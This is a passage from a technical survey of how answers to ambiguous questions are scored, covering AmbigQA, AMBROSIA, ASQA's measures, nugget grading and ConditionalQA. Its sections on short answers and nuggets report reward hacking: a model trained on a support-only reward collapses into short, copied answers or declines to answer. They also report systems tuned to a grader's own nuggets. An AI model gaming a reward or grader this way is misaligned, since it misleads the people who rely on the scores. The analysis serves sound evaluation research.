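EDIT-F1 compares only the words that each rewrite adds to the original question or removes from it, and calculates F1 between the two lists of edits. In an example from Min and colleagues, the original question is "Who made the play the crucible?" and the reference rewrite is "Who wrote the play the crucible?" The reference edits are to remove "made" and add "wrote". If a system's rewrite is "Who made the play the crucible in 2012?", its edits are to add "in" and "2012". None of these match the reference edits, so the rewrite scores zero, even though it shares five of the reference's six words. A copied question also scores zero because it has no edits.

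Another of their tests suggests that F1-BLEU depends heavily on the unchanged words. Hiding the original question from the rewriting model cut its F1-BLEU from 14.3 to 6.7, but its EDIT-F1 only from 8.0 to 7.7.

EDIT-F1 still compares words, and it can score a wrong rewrite higher than a right one. The table shows EDIT-F1 scores for four responses to "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", all of which name both kings.

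| Rewritten questions | Answer F1 | EDIT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct king for "until 2 August 1830" and "after 9 August 1830" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same questions with the kings swapped | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct king for "before the July Revolution" and "after the July Revolution" | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Original question copied twice | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The swapped response gets half marks because its questions replace "in" and add "August", as the reference questions do. The third response is correct but uses different words. Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their examples, a system correctly distinguished the founding of New York under the Dutch from its renaming under the English, but its EDIT-F1 was 0.67.

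A low EDIT-F1 can also result from missed answers as well as poor rewrites, because *f* is never above 1 and so the score can't exceed answer F1. Min and colleagues describe a system that finds one of two answers and leaves the question unchanged. Its answer F1 is 0.67 and its EDIT-F1 is zero, even though its real mistake was missing the other answer.

In practice, the rewritten questions had little influence on the overall ranking. *AmbigQA/AmbigNQ README* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) ranks systems on AmbigQA's main leaderboard by the sum of answer F1 on all questions and EDIT-F1. Their best model scored 35.9 for answer F1 and 6.3 for EDIT-F1 on the test set, so the answers supplied 85% of its total.

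### Matching database queries by their results

Two wordings of an answer are hard to compare automatically, but two database queries are easier, because a program can run both and check whether they return the same result. Text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into the standard database query language, SQL, rely on this. Queries that look quite different may return the same rows, and moving a single pair of brackets may change which rows a query returns. In a query for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, for example, the brackets determine whether the budget applies to the horror films.

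Saparina and Lapata (2024) built the *AMBROSIA* benchmark on this principle. They count a question as ambiguous if it can correspond to at least two queries that return different results from the given database, ignoring layout and format. The benchmark covers three kinds of ambiguity and has 4,242 queries and 846 databases from 16 fields, such as banking and health.

| Kind | Example | Readings |
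|---|---|---|
| Scope | What activities does each gym offer? | The classes that all gyms have in common, or a separate list for each gym |
| Attachment | Show screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts | The contract type applies to both groups, or only to the editors |
| Vagueness | A question about a banking institution | The bank, the branch, or both |

A question is ambiguous only if the database supports more than one reading. If the database contained a single gym, the classes common to all gyms would be that gym's own list, and the question would have only one reading. Saparina and Lapata therefore had a language model design databases that support the ambiguity, for example with several gyms that all offer yoga alongside other classes. They kept 881 of the 1,883 designs it proposed for the key concepts. For scope and attachment ambiguities, a program wrote the reference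 queries and ran them to confirm that the results differed and were not empty. Human annotators wrote the questions and a plain-language version of each reading.

Comparing results is more objective than comparing words, but a wrong query can still return the right rows by chance. If every thriller in a table has a 20M budget, for example, a query that ignores the budget still returns the correct thrillers. The risk is greater in small databases, and Ambrosia's tables average only three to five rows. Comparing results can also be too strict. Saparina and Lapata found that some of a later model's errors were queries that followed a correct reading but added an unrequested ID column.

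AmbiQT, which Bhaskar and colleagues built in 2023, alters the databases in Spider, an established text-to-SQL dataset, so that a question fits two queries. One method replaces a column or table name with two synonyms, so that "How many singers do we have?" could refer to a table of artists or a table of performers. Another stores an average in its own column, so that a system could look it up or calculate it. Every question has exactly two reference queries.

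Saparina and Lapata consider such databases unrealistic, because a sensible designer wouldn't store the same information twice. The duplication also complicates scoring, because if two synonymous columns hold the same values, both queries return the same result. Comparing results alone then cannot show whether a system found one reading or both.

### Single, average and full coverage

Coverage is an average over readings, so very different systems can have the same coverage of 50%. One may answer exactly one of two readings on every question, while another answers both readings on half the questions and neither on the rest. Single coverage and full coverage distinguish them, because the first system has a single coverage of 100% and a full coverage of 0%, while the second has 50% on both. Average coverage always lies between single and full coverage, and it is exactly halfway when every question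 has two readings.

*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) reports both measures for a system called DisambigParse. The system first uses a language model to list possible readings in plain language. For "return the rating of each hotel", these might be the number of stars and the guests' review scores. A second model, trained for this task, adds readings that the first one missed, such as a request for both kinds of rating. A third model then turns each reading into a query.

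Saparina and Lapata compared DisambigParse with a model trained to write all the queries directly. The table shows the results on 131 ambiguous Ambrosia questions, after both systems had trained on other Ambrosia questions. The average coverage for DisambigParse comes from their later work on intent. The average for the direct model is an estimate, halfway between its single and full coverage. The same estimate for DisambigParse is 59.2%, close to the reported 59.7%, because most Ambrosia questions have two readings.

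| System | Single coverage | Average coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisambigParse | 87.8% | 59.7% | 30.5% |
| Direct query writing | 77.1% | about 72% | 66.4% |

DisambigParse scores higher than the direct model on single coverage but clearly lower on the other two measures. Of the 131 questions, it found at least one reading for 115 and every reading for 40, leaving 75 partly answered. The direct model found at least one reading for 101 and every reading for 87, leaving 14 partly answered. A developer who saw only single coverage would pick the system that usually misses at least one reading.

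The direct model's advantage comes from training on similar questions. When both systems were trained on AmbiQT instead and tested on the full Ambrosia test set, DisambigParse had a single coverage of 84.4% and a full coverage of 18.8%, compared with 38.0% and 0.4% for the direct model.

Full coverage is strict partly because errors accumulate. If a system has an independent 80% chance of answering each reading correctly, it will get every reading right on 64% of questions with two readings and on 33% of questions with five. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a system failed to notice the ambiguity. When Saparina and Lapata gave their query-writing model the correct readings from Ambrosia, so that it only had to translate them into SQL, its full coverage was still 49.0%.

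Neither single nor full coverage penalizes extra answers. In their later work, Saparina and Lapata measured the precision of DisambigParse on the same 131 questions at 26.3%, so about three in four of its queries matched no reading. Together with its coverage, this implies roughly five queries per question, while the questions have 2.3 readings on average. Some of the extra queries may be repeats, since the system can produce the same reading in two wordings. Saparina and Lapata argue that users can ignore irrelevant readings, which seems reasonable for a list of five with clear labels but less so when another program runs the queries.

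Answer F1 penalizes extra answers, so it can rank systems differently from full coverage. Saparina and Lapata also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on Ambrosia's ambiguous questions at several levels of reasoning effort. The F1 values below are the harmonic means of the reported averages.

| Effort | Precision | Average coverage | F1 | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.2% | 45.6% | 49.1% | 8.4% |
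| High | 45.7% | 50.3% | 47.9% | 16.0% |

With more reasoning, the model found a few more readings but also added more wrong queries, so full coverage nearly doubled and F1 fell slightly. Newer models still fall far short of full coverage with prompting alone at either reasoning setting, although a small model that Saparina and Lapata trained for the task reached 74.1%.

AmbigQA's first results show a similar gap between finding one answer and finding them all, though they are now only of historical interest. On development questions with several reference answers, the best model that Min and colleagues built in 2020 had a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 25.3%. Its outputs averaged 3.0 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 6.7 for the reference answers. Min and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 questions by hand, 28 of which had several reference answers. The model found all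 the answers for one of those 28 questions, some for 20 and none for seven, so its single coverage (at least one answer found) was 75% and its full coverage (all answers found) was 4%.

Two papers can report different scores for identical outputs if they average differently. In the same results, the harmonic mean of 49.6 and 25.3 is 33.5, but Min and colleagues report an answer F1 of 31.7, probably because they calculated F1 for each question and then averaged. This usually gives a different result from combining the average precision and recall. Lee, Kim and colleagues instead add up the matches over the whole dataset before dividing, which gives more weight to questions with many readings. If a system answers both readings of one question and none of the eight readings of another, its coverage is 50% averaged over questions and 20% pooled over readings.

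### Equal and unequal weights

All of these measures treat the readings of a question as equally important. The alternative is to weight each reading by the probability that a user means it:

weighted coverage = the sum, over all readings, of (probability of the reading) × (1 if the response answers it correctly, otherwise 0)

Ordinary and weighted coverage can differ, as with the question about "Americano", which could mean the 2011 film *Americano* or the 1916 film *The Americano*. Suppose nine users in ten mean the 2011 film. A response about that film alone has an ordinary coverage of 0.5 and a weighted coverage of 0.9. The weighted figure is the share of users who get the answer they wanted, while the ordinary figure is a better measure of whether the system neglects the less common reading.

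Researchers who evaluate search engines faced this choice earlier, because a short query can also mean several things. *Subtopic recall*, the share of a query's subtopics that appear in the first few results, is ordinary coverage applied to a list of web pages. *Intent-aware* measures instead score the list separately for each possible meaning, using a standard measure such as precision, then average the scores, weighted by how likely each meaning is.

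Weighting by probability does not prevent double counting, however. Suppose a search for "Americano" returns two pages, with the same nine-to-one split among users. If both pages are about the 2011 film, subtopic recall is 0.5 and intent-aware precision is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If there is one page about each film, subtopic recall rises to 1, but intent-aware precision falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Precision counts the second page about the same film as another success, much as AmbigQA's printed formula counts a repeated beach. An intent-aware measure of whether the user finds at least one relevant page would give 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

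Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, argue that collecting the true distribution of what users mean is impractical, since it changes with time, place and the person asking, so they use samples from it instead. For AmbigQA, they take the answers that annotators gave in Natural Questions and look up which reading each one belongs to. In their SAMPLED setting, a system's answer must match the reading behind a sampled answer. In the UNIFORM setting, they test every reading of a question and weight them equally.

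Scores depend heavily on whether readings are sampled or counted equally. GPT-3, long obsolete but the strongest model in the comparison on these questions, scored 51.8% in the SAMPLED setting and 22.7% in the UNIFORM setting when it answered directly. Part of the gap arises because AmbigQA's ambiguous questions have about three readings on average, so a system that gives one answer can't score much above a third when all readings count equally. It can score far higher on sampled readings if one reading dominates.

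Zhang and Choi then gave GPT-3 a clarifying question and the user's reply to specify the intended reading. Its score rose by 18.1 points in the UNIFORM setting and by 10.0 in the SAMPLED setting, so clarification appears nearly twice as valuable when rare readings count as much as common ones. Even then, GPT-3 was right on 61.8% of sampled readings but only 40.8% of all readings. The ceiling on single answers can't explain that gap once the reading is specified. GPT-3 had probably learned less about the rarer readings, such as the little-known writer of a famous song.

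The samples are only a rough guide to what users want. The Natural Questions annotators had not typed the queries, and they worked from a Wikipedia page that Google's search engine had selected. If that page was about the 2011 film, an annotator had little chance to choose the 1916 one. The SAMPLED setting may therefore exaggerate how strongly users favour the most prominent reading.

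## Scoring a paragraph that covers several readings

A paragraph that covers several readings is harder to score than a list. The answers are mixed in with dates, causes and other names, so the scorer has to find them and check that the paragraph matches each one to the right reading. ASQA is the main test for this kind of response, and recent papers on long answers still use some of its measures.

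### ASQA's reference paragraphs

Stelmakh and colleagues built ASQA from AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, leaving out disputed items and very long lists of readings. It has 6,316 questions: 4,353 for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing. Each training question has one reference paragraph, and each of the others has two. The paragraphs average about 65 words and have to meet four requirements:

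- **Completeness.** The paragraph contains the correct answer to every reading, in a suitable context.
- **Comprehensiveness.** It explains why the question is ambiguous and how the answers relate to each other.
- **Fluency.** It reads as one coherent text.
- **Attributability.** Its content comes from an identifiable source, in this case Wikipedia.

Twenty-seven native English speakers wrote the paragraphs after a self-study session, a video lesson and an exam. They worked from AmbigQA's list of readings and took about 15 minutes per question. Their software warned them when a draft lacked a listed answer, but they could override the warning if they had used equivalent wording. The warning helps explain why the finished paragraphs contain nearly all the listed answers word for word. A system without the list could write an equally good paragraph but score lower because it worded the answers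 differently.

### Four measures

*STR-EM* (string exact match) is the share of readings whose short answer appears word for word in the paragraph, averaged over questions. It is coverage measured by string matching. As with answer F1, a response that swaps the two kings of France still gets full marks.

*Disambig-F1* is meant to catch such errors. For each reading, the scorer takes AmbigQA's narrower question and gives it, together with the paragraph, to a small reading-comprehension model. This model, a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0, has to find the answer in the paragraph. The scorer then compares the model's answer with the reference answer by word overlap:

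Disambig-F1 for one question = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all *n* readings, of the word-overlap F1 between the model's answer and the reference answer

The dataset's score is the average over questions. Disambig-F1 measures coverage with partial credit, despite its name. Its F1 measures word overlap, and the formula does not count extra claims in the paragraph.

*ROUGE-L* compares the wording of the whole paragraph with a reference paragraph. It finds the longest series of words that both paragraphs contain in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. If that series has *L* words, the score is 2*L* divided by the combined length of the two paragraphs. ASQA has two references per question and uses the higher score. The two references average 49.6 against each other, compared with 16.9 for pairs of answers in ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit. Stelmakh and colleagues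 caution that ASQA's writers may have agreed more because they shared a list of readings.

The overall score, *DR* (for Disambiguation-ROUGE), is the geometric mean of two of these measures:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Like F1, DR is low when either part is low. STR-EM is not included because it is meant to measure the same thing as Disambig-F1.

Here is an invented response to the French question: "Charles X ruled France until 2 August 1830, when the July Revolution forced him to abdicate. His cousin Louis-Philippe became king on 9 August." Both names appear, so STR-EM is 1. Suppose the reading-comprehension model answers the question about the earlier ruler with "Charles X" and the one about the later ruler with "His cousin Louis-Philippe". The first answer scores 1. The second scores 0.5 because only one of its three words is in the reference. Disambig-F1 is therefore 0.75.

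This example calculates ROUGE-L against a single invented reference: "Charles X was king of France until 2 August 1830. After the July Revolution, Louis-Philippe became king on 9 August." With "Louis-Philippe" counted as one word, the response has 24 words, the reference has 20, and the longest shared series has 16. ROUGE-L is therefore 32/44, or 0.73, and DR is √(0.75 × 0.73), or 0.74. The table compares this response with three variants. The scores for the last variant assume that the filler matches nothing in the reference and doesn't change the reading-comprehension model's answers.

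| Response | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kings, correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Both kings, swapped | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| First sentence only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Both kings, correct, plus 76 words of filler | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Disambig-F1 penalizes the swap, which has no effect on STR-EM. The last two rows show a weakness of DR, which scores a response that leaves out one king above a complete one with filler. ROUGE-L would be just as low if the 76 extra words were useful background missing from the reference.

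### What the validation shows

Stelmakh and colleagues tested these measures on six sets of answers. One set used a single Wikipedia passage retrieved for each question. Three contained paragraphs by T5, a language model small by 2022 standards, which was given zero, one or five retrieved passages. People wrote the other two, with and without AmbigQA's list. The researchers themselves judged the answers to 45 questions without knowing their source. They checked which of the narrower questions each answer resolved, then compared the answers in pairs for overall quality.

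| Answers | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR | Human-judged accuracy | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved passage | 196.8 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| T5, no passages | 62.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 21.1 |
| T5, one passage | 63.0 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 36.5 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| T5, five passages | 71.6 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 32.1 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
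| People without the list | 73.5 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| People with the list | 64.8 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 94.3 | 88.9 |

The DR column is the geometric mean of the two columns before it. For T5 with five passages, √(26.4 × 39.2) is about 32.2, which matches the published 32.1 apart from rounding.

Disambig-F1 correlated with human-judged accuracy at 99.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. DR correlated with overall preference at 95.0, slightly above the 92.9 for Disambig-F1 alone, but Stelmakh and colleagues say this difference is not statistically significant.

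These correlations are based on only six points, two of which are human answers that score far above the rest. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 95.0 runs from about 60 to 99. The measures clearly separate people from the systems of 2022, and systems with retrieval from the one without, but whether they can rank similar systems is much less certain. Among the three machine systems that used retrieval, T5 with five passages has the highest DR and the lowest human preference.

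Those preferences are imprecise because each system's score comes from only 45 comparisons, one per question. Counting ties as half a win, T5 with one passage won 18.5 and the raw passage won 17.

Stelmakh and colleagues argue from the 99.3 that Disambig-F1 ranks systems in the same order as people do. In their results, however, Disambig-F1 places T5 with five passages just above the raw passage, while human judges could resolve 36.1% of the narrower questions from the passage and only 28.0% from T5's summary. The automatic scores use all 948 development questions and the human scores use 45, so some of this disagreement may be due to chance.

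Disambig-F1 also has a practical ceiling well below 100. The reference paragraphs score 77.4, although people found 94.3% of the answers in them, so the reading-comprehension model misses many answers that people can find. A system that scores 60 is therefore only about 17 points below the reference paragraphs.

### Padding a paragraph

A response's STR-EM and Disambig-F1 scores rise with each correct answer it includes, and wrong or irrelevant claims don't directly lower them. The raw passage in the table beats T5 with one passage by 11.4 points on STR-EM and 4.6 on Disambig-F1, but it is three times as long. T5 was summarizing that same passage, so it evidently lost some of the answers. Judges still liked the two about equally.

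False claims can also go unpenalized. Asked who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, T5 wrote that Rick Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that Rick Baker won in 2017. It then said that Kriseman beat Baker in 2017. ASQA lists three elections for this question, two won by Kriseman and one by Bill Foster. T5's paragraph contains Kriseman's name, so it gets two-thirds of the marks under STR-EM, even though it contradicts itself and never mentions the 2013 race.

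Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that both measures capture only recall, but they still expect padding to lower scores. Extra text lowers ROUGE-L, and extra names should cause the reading-comprehension model to make more errors, which would lower Disambig-F1.

The second effect is too weak to stop padding. Stelmakh and colleagues also scored the top five retrieved passages together, without summarizing them. This text scored about 44.8 on Disambig-F1, 14.4 points below a T5 model given the correct supporting documents. That is 19 points above the single passage and nearly six above people who wrote answers without the list. The additional passages contain many distracting names, but the correct answers they add affect the score more.

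ROUGE-L is a stronger check. A 197-word response can't score above about 50 against a 65-word reference, even if it contains every word of the reference in order. Five passages of that length total nearly a thousand words and can't score much above 12. This would limit their DR to about 24, below the 26.9 for the single passage, so DR discourages a system from pasting in everything it finds. However, ROUGE-L is a poor guide to whether the content is right. T5 without retrieval scored 31.0 on it, more than the raw passage, although judges could answer only 8.4% of the narrower questions from its responses.

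### How recent papers score ASQA

Most recent work on ASQA reports STR-EM, under names such as "exact match" or "EM recall", and often omits DR. This practice follows ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, which includes ASQA's development questions. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ALCE protocol, which adds separate scores for fluency and citations. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measures answer quality only by exact match and also reports citation scores.

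Exact match is easy to run and reproduce, but without ROUGE-L it doesn't penalize a system for writing more. It also tends to overstate accuracy. In the 2022 results, exact match for the three T5 systems and the raw passage was 2 to 13 points higher than human-judged accuracy, presumably because the text of a correct answer can appear in a sentence that doesn't answer the question.

*Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) reports length for this reason, along with Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L. Its own system, which uses a document's headings to decide which parts to read, gave answers averaging 49 words and scored 46.1 on exact match. An earlier system built on ChatGPT averaged 107 words and scored 45.0. Those scores are close, but the shorter answers lead on Disambig-F1 by 37.1 to 31.9. Of two older systems in the same comparison, Open-RAG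 beats Self-RAG on exact match (39.9 to 37.5) but loses on Disambig-F1 (24.0 to 27.5).

The next table gives exact-match scores from several papers. All of these systems had retrieved text to work from.

| System | Exact match | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieved passage, unedited | 45.0 | Stelmakh and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 41.3 | Peng and colleagues |
| A 7B model trained to correct its citations | 43.1 | Peng and colleagues |
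| ChatGPT, with document headings guiding retrieval | 46.1 | *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* |

A raw passage from 2022 matches or beats most of the later systems on this measure, so progress since then looks slight. But the passage was 197 words long, and a single number per system doesn't show that length.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.5 on exact match in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), but 35.1 in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026). Both papers supplied five retrieved passages per question, but the 2025 paper first broke them into short factual claims. Prompts and answer lengths may also differ. The 2025 paper's own 8B model, trained to use only the claims it receives, scored 61.5. That is 9 points above plain Llama in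 the same paper, a smaller difference than the 17 points between the two papers' scores for plain Llama.

Among the newer models that Pham and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B scored 45.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.2. All the scores above come from small or old models given a handful of passages. None comes from a frontier model of late 2026, so we can't tell from them how well the best current systems would do.

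Citation scores measure attributability, ASQA's fourth requirement, which neither STR-EM nor DR covers. The scores depend on which text counts as the source. Mody gave a small Qwen model summaries of the retrieved passages, about 8% of the original length. Citation precision was 0.86 when an automatic checker compared the model's claims with the summaries they cited, but 0.12 when Mody traced the summaries back to the original passages and checked the claims against those. Mody cautions that the tracing can miss real support and that the same checker performs both steps, so the true drop may be smaller, but a reader who wants to verify the answer still needs the original passage.

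### Rewarding short answers

A system can raise a score based only on precision by saying less, which is the opposite of the problem with exact match. Pham and colleagues measured this on ASQA by training Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages.

| Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA | Supported sentences | Words | Text copied from passages | Exact match |
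|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 45.5 |
| Plain training on support | 98.9% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 20.2 |

Plain training nearly maximized the reward, but the answers shrank to about a fifth of their length and lost two-fifths of their coverage. Much of the remaining text was copied from the passages, because a copied sentence is almost certain to be supported by its source. With a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were empty ones such as "The song was released."

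Pham and colleagues then rewarded individual sentences that were supported, were in the model's own words, and went beyond what the question already said. With this reward, exact match was 44.9, close to where it started. On average across five datasets, answers grew from 97 to 109 words, and the number of supported sentences in the model's own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0. The reward prevents the collapse but doesn't raise coverage on ASQA. This is unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on whether a sentence answers a missing reading, so a model could earn it with five well-supported sentences about Charles X.

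Formula 1 data allows a cleaner test of precision-only scoring, because a program can list every fact that mattered to a race decision, such as the pit laps and the tyres. In a 2026 comparison of six frontier models using this data, the most precise model in Portuguese, grok-4.3, covered only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score. The effect on rankings is smaller than this suggests, because grok-4.3's F1 score was less than 0.01 below fifth place, and in English the two most precise models also had the two highest F1 scores.

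Asking the models to state every fact the data supported didn't improve coverage overall. Five of the models covered 60% of the facts on average with a neutral prompt but 47% with this request, and only two of the five improved. Most of the drop came from grok-4.3, which fell from 84% to 27%; the average for the other four fell from about 55% to 52%. It isn't clear why the request would reduce coverage, but the result suggests that a misunderstanding about how much detail the user wants doesn't fully explain the short answers.

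### Grading fact by fact

Many evaluators now replace string matching with *nuggets*, short facts that a good response should contain. The method dates from 2003, when human assessors first used it for answers to open questions at TREC, a long-running series of search-system evaluations. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls it the standard for long responses. Language models have reduced the human work involved, because they can write the nuggets and check responses against them.

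Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe a system called AutoNuggetizer that does both with GPT-4o:

1. The model reads documents relevant to the question and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each.
2. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good response must contain it, or "okay" if it is merely useful. The top 20 nuggets stay on the list.
3. It reads each response and marks every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.

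The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that a response fully supports, with no credit for partial support. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the paper shows five nuggets, four of them vital. GPT-4o judged that one response fully supported two of the vital nuggets, including that the rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans. It judged that the response only partially supported a third, that the rulers exchanged captives for firearms. On these five nuggets, the response would score 2/4, or 0.5.

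For the French question, the vital nuggets might be "Charles X ruled until 2 August 1830" and "Louis-Philippe ruled from 9 August 1830", with the July Revolution as an okay nugget. A judge model should reject a paragraph that swaps the kings, and unlike STR-EM, it could recognize a nickname. The okay nugget would give some credit for explaining why there are two answers, which is ASQA's second requirement. But if the documents used to build the nugget list are all about Charles X, the list will have no nugget about Louis-Philippe.

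Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic version with human grading on 45 sets of responses submitted to TREC in 2024. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.887 when people edited the model's nuggets and graded the responses. It was 0.727 when people wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question, though that comparison covers only 20 questions.

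Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the comparison. The method is therefore useful for judging which of two systems is generally better, but unreliable for finding out why a system failed on a particular question. Using human-edited nuggets and automating only the grading raised the per-question average from 0.49 to 0.66. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of nuggets. GPT-4o also graded more strictly than people. On the same nuggets, it marked 27.2% as fully supported, while the human assessors marked 35.6%, and it gave "partially supported" nearly three times as often.

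Strict grading works poorly when a question has few nuggets. For this reason, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which applied AutoNuggetizer to about 5,100 pairs of chatbot responses, replaced the strict vital score with one that counts all nuggets and gives credit for partial support. Ambiguous factual questions have the same problem. If a question has two readings and one vital nugget for each, a response can score only 0, 0.5 or 1.

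Nugget scores like these measure only recall, so padding remains a risk. TREC limited it by capping responses at 400 words, which is more than a question about two kings needs. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), the list can include "avoid" nuggets, which lower the score of a response that contains them. An evaluator could add "Napoleon ruled France in 1830", but this catches only errors that someone anticipated. ARGUE, a framework described in *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), reports precision over the sentences of a response alongside nugget recall. That seems better suited to covering several readings, because it can penalize an unforeseen false claim without penalizing a useful sentence for its length.

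Systems can also be tailored to a fixed list of nuggets. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) gave a system the nuggets that the grader would use, and its nugget recall rose by 44 to 59%. When the system also filtered its text with the grader's prompt, several scores reached 0.97 to 0.99. The paper doesn't regard these gains as real achievements. ASQA has a milder form of this problem because AmbigQA's development answers have been public since 2020. A recent model may score well on STR-EM partly because its training data included the list of readings.

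## Grading hedged answers

"Probably Louis-Philippe" and "If you mean the end of the year, Louis-Philippe" are both hedges, but the user should check the facts after the first and only has to remember what they were asking after the second. A grader that treats the two alike will either penalize helpful conditions or reward guesswork.

### Four kinds of hedge

| Hedge | Response to the French question | What the doubt concerns | Answer F1 |
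|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt word on one answer | "Probably Louis-Philippe." | Usually the facts | 0.67 |
| Conditional answer | "If you mean the end of the year, Louis-Philippe." | The user's meaning | 0.67 |
| Unexplained list of guesses | "Charles X or Louis-Philippe." | Unclear | 1.00 |
| One answer with a note | "Louis-Philippe, though it depends on the month." | The user's meaning | 0.67 |

Graders can sort hedges by who could resolve the doubt. A user who asks who was king of France in 1830 can say which part of the year they meant, but can't tell the model whether its recall of French history is accurate. An unexplained answer of "Charles X or Louis-Philippe" is hard to classify because the model could have recalled both reigns correctly and left out the dates, or it could be guessing between two names.

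Answer F1 does not account for hedging, so the list scores highest even though it is arguably the least useful of the four. The note in the last row gets no credit because it mentions another reading without answering it.

### Scoring an answer with its conditions

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) is a dataset of questions about British public policy, and its scoring formula checks whether each answer comes with the right conditions. Each question comes with a policy document and a short account of the user's situation. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help with the funeral costs. The answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work. The uncertainty is about Ann's circumstances rather than the meaning of her question, but she can resolve it herself, as she could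 an ambiguity.

A system must return every answer, each with a list of the conditions that the user's account leaves open. Conditions are whole passages of the document, so a program can compare two lists without judging their wording. If the system gives *m* answers and the reference set has *n*, the score is:

score = (1/*n*) × (the highest total, over all ways of pairing the answers, of answer score × condition F1) × penalty

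The answer score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A second version gives partial credit for word overlap. Condition F1 compares the two lists of conditions, and two empty lists count as a perfect match. If the system gives *m* answers and the reference has *n*, the penalty is 1 when *m* is no larger than *n* and *e*^(1 − *m*/*n*) when *m* is larger.

Suppose the French question has two reference answers, Charles X with the condition "until 2 August" and Louis-Philippe with "from 9 August".

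| Response | Answers only | With conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Charles X (until 2 August); Louis-Philippe (from 9 August) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Charles X; Louis-Philippe, no conditions | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both kings, conditions swapped | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Charles X (until 2 August); Louis-Philippe, no condition | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Charles X (until 2 August) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Charles X (until 2 August); Napoleon | 0.50 | 0.50 |
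| Both kings with correct conditions; Napoleon | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the last row, *m* is 3 and *n* is 2, so the penalty is *e*^(−0.5), or 0.61. Like Disambig-F1, the formula detects swapped kings, but it doesn't need a reading-comprehension model. It also distinguishes the unexplained list from a covering answer, which answer F1 can't do.

However, the penalty for extra answers is uneven. Adding Napoleon to a complete answer lowers the score by 0.39, but adding him to an answer that names one king does not lower it, because the total of two answers does not exceed the number in the reference set. A system that knows one answer can therefore guess the second without risking a lower score. Under answer F1, adding Napoleon would lower the score from 0.67 to 0.50.

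Systems in 2021 handled conditions poorly. The best model answered 64.9% of yes/no questions correctly, barely above the 62.2% from always answering "yes", and its score fell to 49.1% when conditions were also graded. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the systems that scored best with conditions included never predicted any. Such a system gets full marks for each correct answer that needs no condition and zero for the rest, so a middling score doesn't prove that a system can find conditions.

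In *Chain of Condition*, Lin, Lai and Feng (2024) found an even larger drop for GPT-3.5. With a plain prompt, its exact-match score fell from 59.5 for answers alone to 23.9 with conditions. They then had the model list the conditions in the document and check each one against the user's account, and used a short program to work out which ones still mattered. That raised the scores to 64.6 and 52.9.

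The last step matters because an unnecessary condition also lowers the score. In the paper's example, a partner qualifies for a childbirth benefit if he is the child's biological father or has lived with the mother for three years. Once the user has said that he is the father, the three-year condition is irrelevant. Two other conditions remain open, so a response that lists those two and the three-year condition has a condition precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80.

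### Errors in the scorer and its references

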